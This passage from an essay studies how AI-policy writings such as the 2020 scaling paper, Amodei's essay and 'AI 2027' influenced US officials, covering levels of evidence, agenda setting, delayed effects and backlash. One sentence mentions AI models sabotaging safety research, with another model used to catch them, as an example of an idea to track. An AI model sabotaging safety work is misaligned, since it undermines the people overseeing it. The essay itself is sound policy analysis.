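| The 2020 scaling paper and Buchanan | 4, adopts | He said that it and GPT-3 convinced him, and his 2020 article supports this | White House papers from 2021 and 2022 |

No text published since June 2024 rises above level three. One reason is that people talk more freely once they leave government. Sullivan, Buchanan, McGuire and Chhabra have all given long interviews since leaving, while many of the Trump officials who made the later decisions are still in office. The gap between the 2020 paper and the later essays may shrink when those officials write memoirs.

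The September 2026 accord has the best chance of moving up several levels at once, because its drafts should show whether officials added the outside audits before or after Amodei's essay appeared.

A higher level also does not mean a larger effect. Von der Leyen's office cited Amodei as the source for one sentence in a budget speech. If his essay changed even one clause of the accord, that change mattered more than the citation, although the evidence now puts it two levels lower.

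### Effects that are harder to see

An essay can change which questions officials ask without changing their answers, an effect known as agenda setting. Sullivan's response to "AI 2027" is a small example. He did not think AGI was certain to arrive even by 2030, but he called people to ask how accurate the scenario was. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, and others said it was less so. He also sent the scenario to people, some of whom may have been in government. If so, they received it from a former national security adviser.

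To measure a text's influence, researchers could count how often officials raise an idea peculiar to it, such as using one AI model to catch another sabotaging safety research. A sudden rise soon after publication, before any company reported such a case, would be fairly good evidence that the text put the idea on officials' agenda. Counting mentions of AGI would not measure this influence, because AI models were improving during the same months, which could also have led officials to mention AGI more.

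The effect may also come late. Sullivan thinks Congress tends to act on complex subjects only after a real-world event, as it did when it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If he is right, an essay could have no visible effect for two years and then supply the plan officials use after an incident, so a study that ended after six months would miss it.

Other texts may help officials who already know what they want to do. Buchanan recalled being told in a meeting that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, but the people in the room were dealing with practice. His group spent 2021 and much of 2022 getting the controls through the government, partly by talking about nuclear weapons. A vivid essay about AI might have helped them win over other departments sooner. It would not have changed the minds of anyone in the group, and a scholar might class their use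 of it as symbolic, but the controls would have come earlier. Evidence of such an effect would be in the files of the departments that had to be persuaded.

Influence can also backfire, which the five levels do not record. An official who reads a warning about superintelligence and scraps a safety rule because he thinks the author is trying to frighten people has reached level five. Klein thought the Biden administration's concern with AI safety had produced a backlash. His example was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said White House staff had told him in May 2024 that two or three large companies would control AI and that there would be no start-ups. Buchanan, who met Andreessen once, replied that the administration's record showed it wanted competition. The May 2024 meeting took place before any of these texts came out, so they cannot have started the backlash, but they may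 have added to it.

Opponents can also borrow a text's argument for their own purposes. Transformer reported that in 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". Anyone who had told officials that the country's survival depended on staying ahead of China had made that argument more persuasive, whatever they thought of the bill. To show that a particular essay backfired, a researcher would need to find an official who became more hostile to safety rules after reading it and cited it as a reason. Sacks comes closest, but he attacked "Doomer narratives" in general without naming one.
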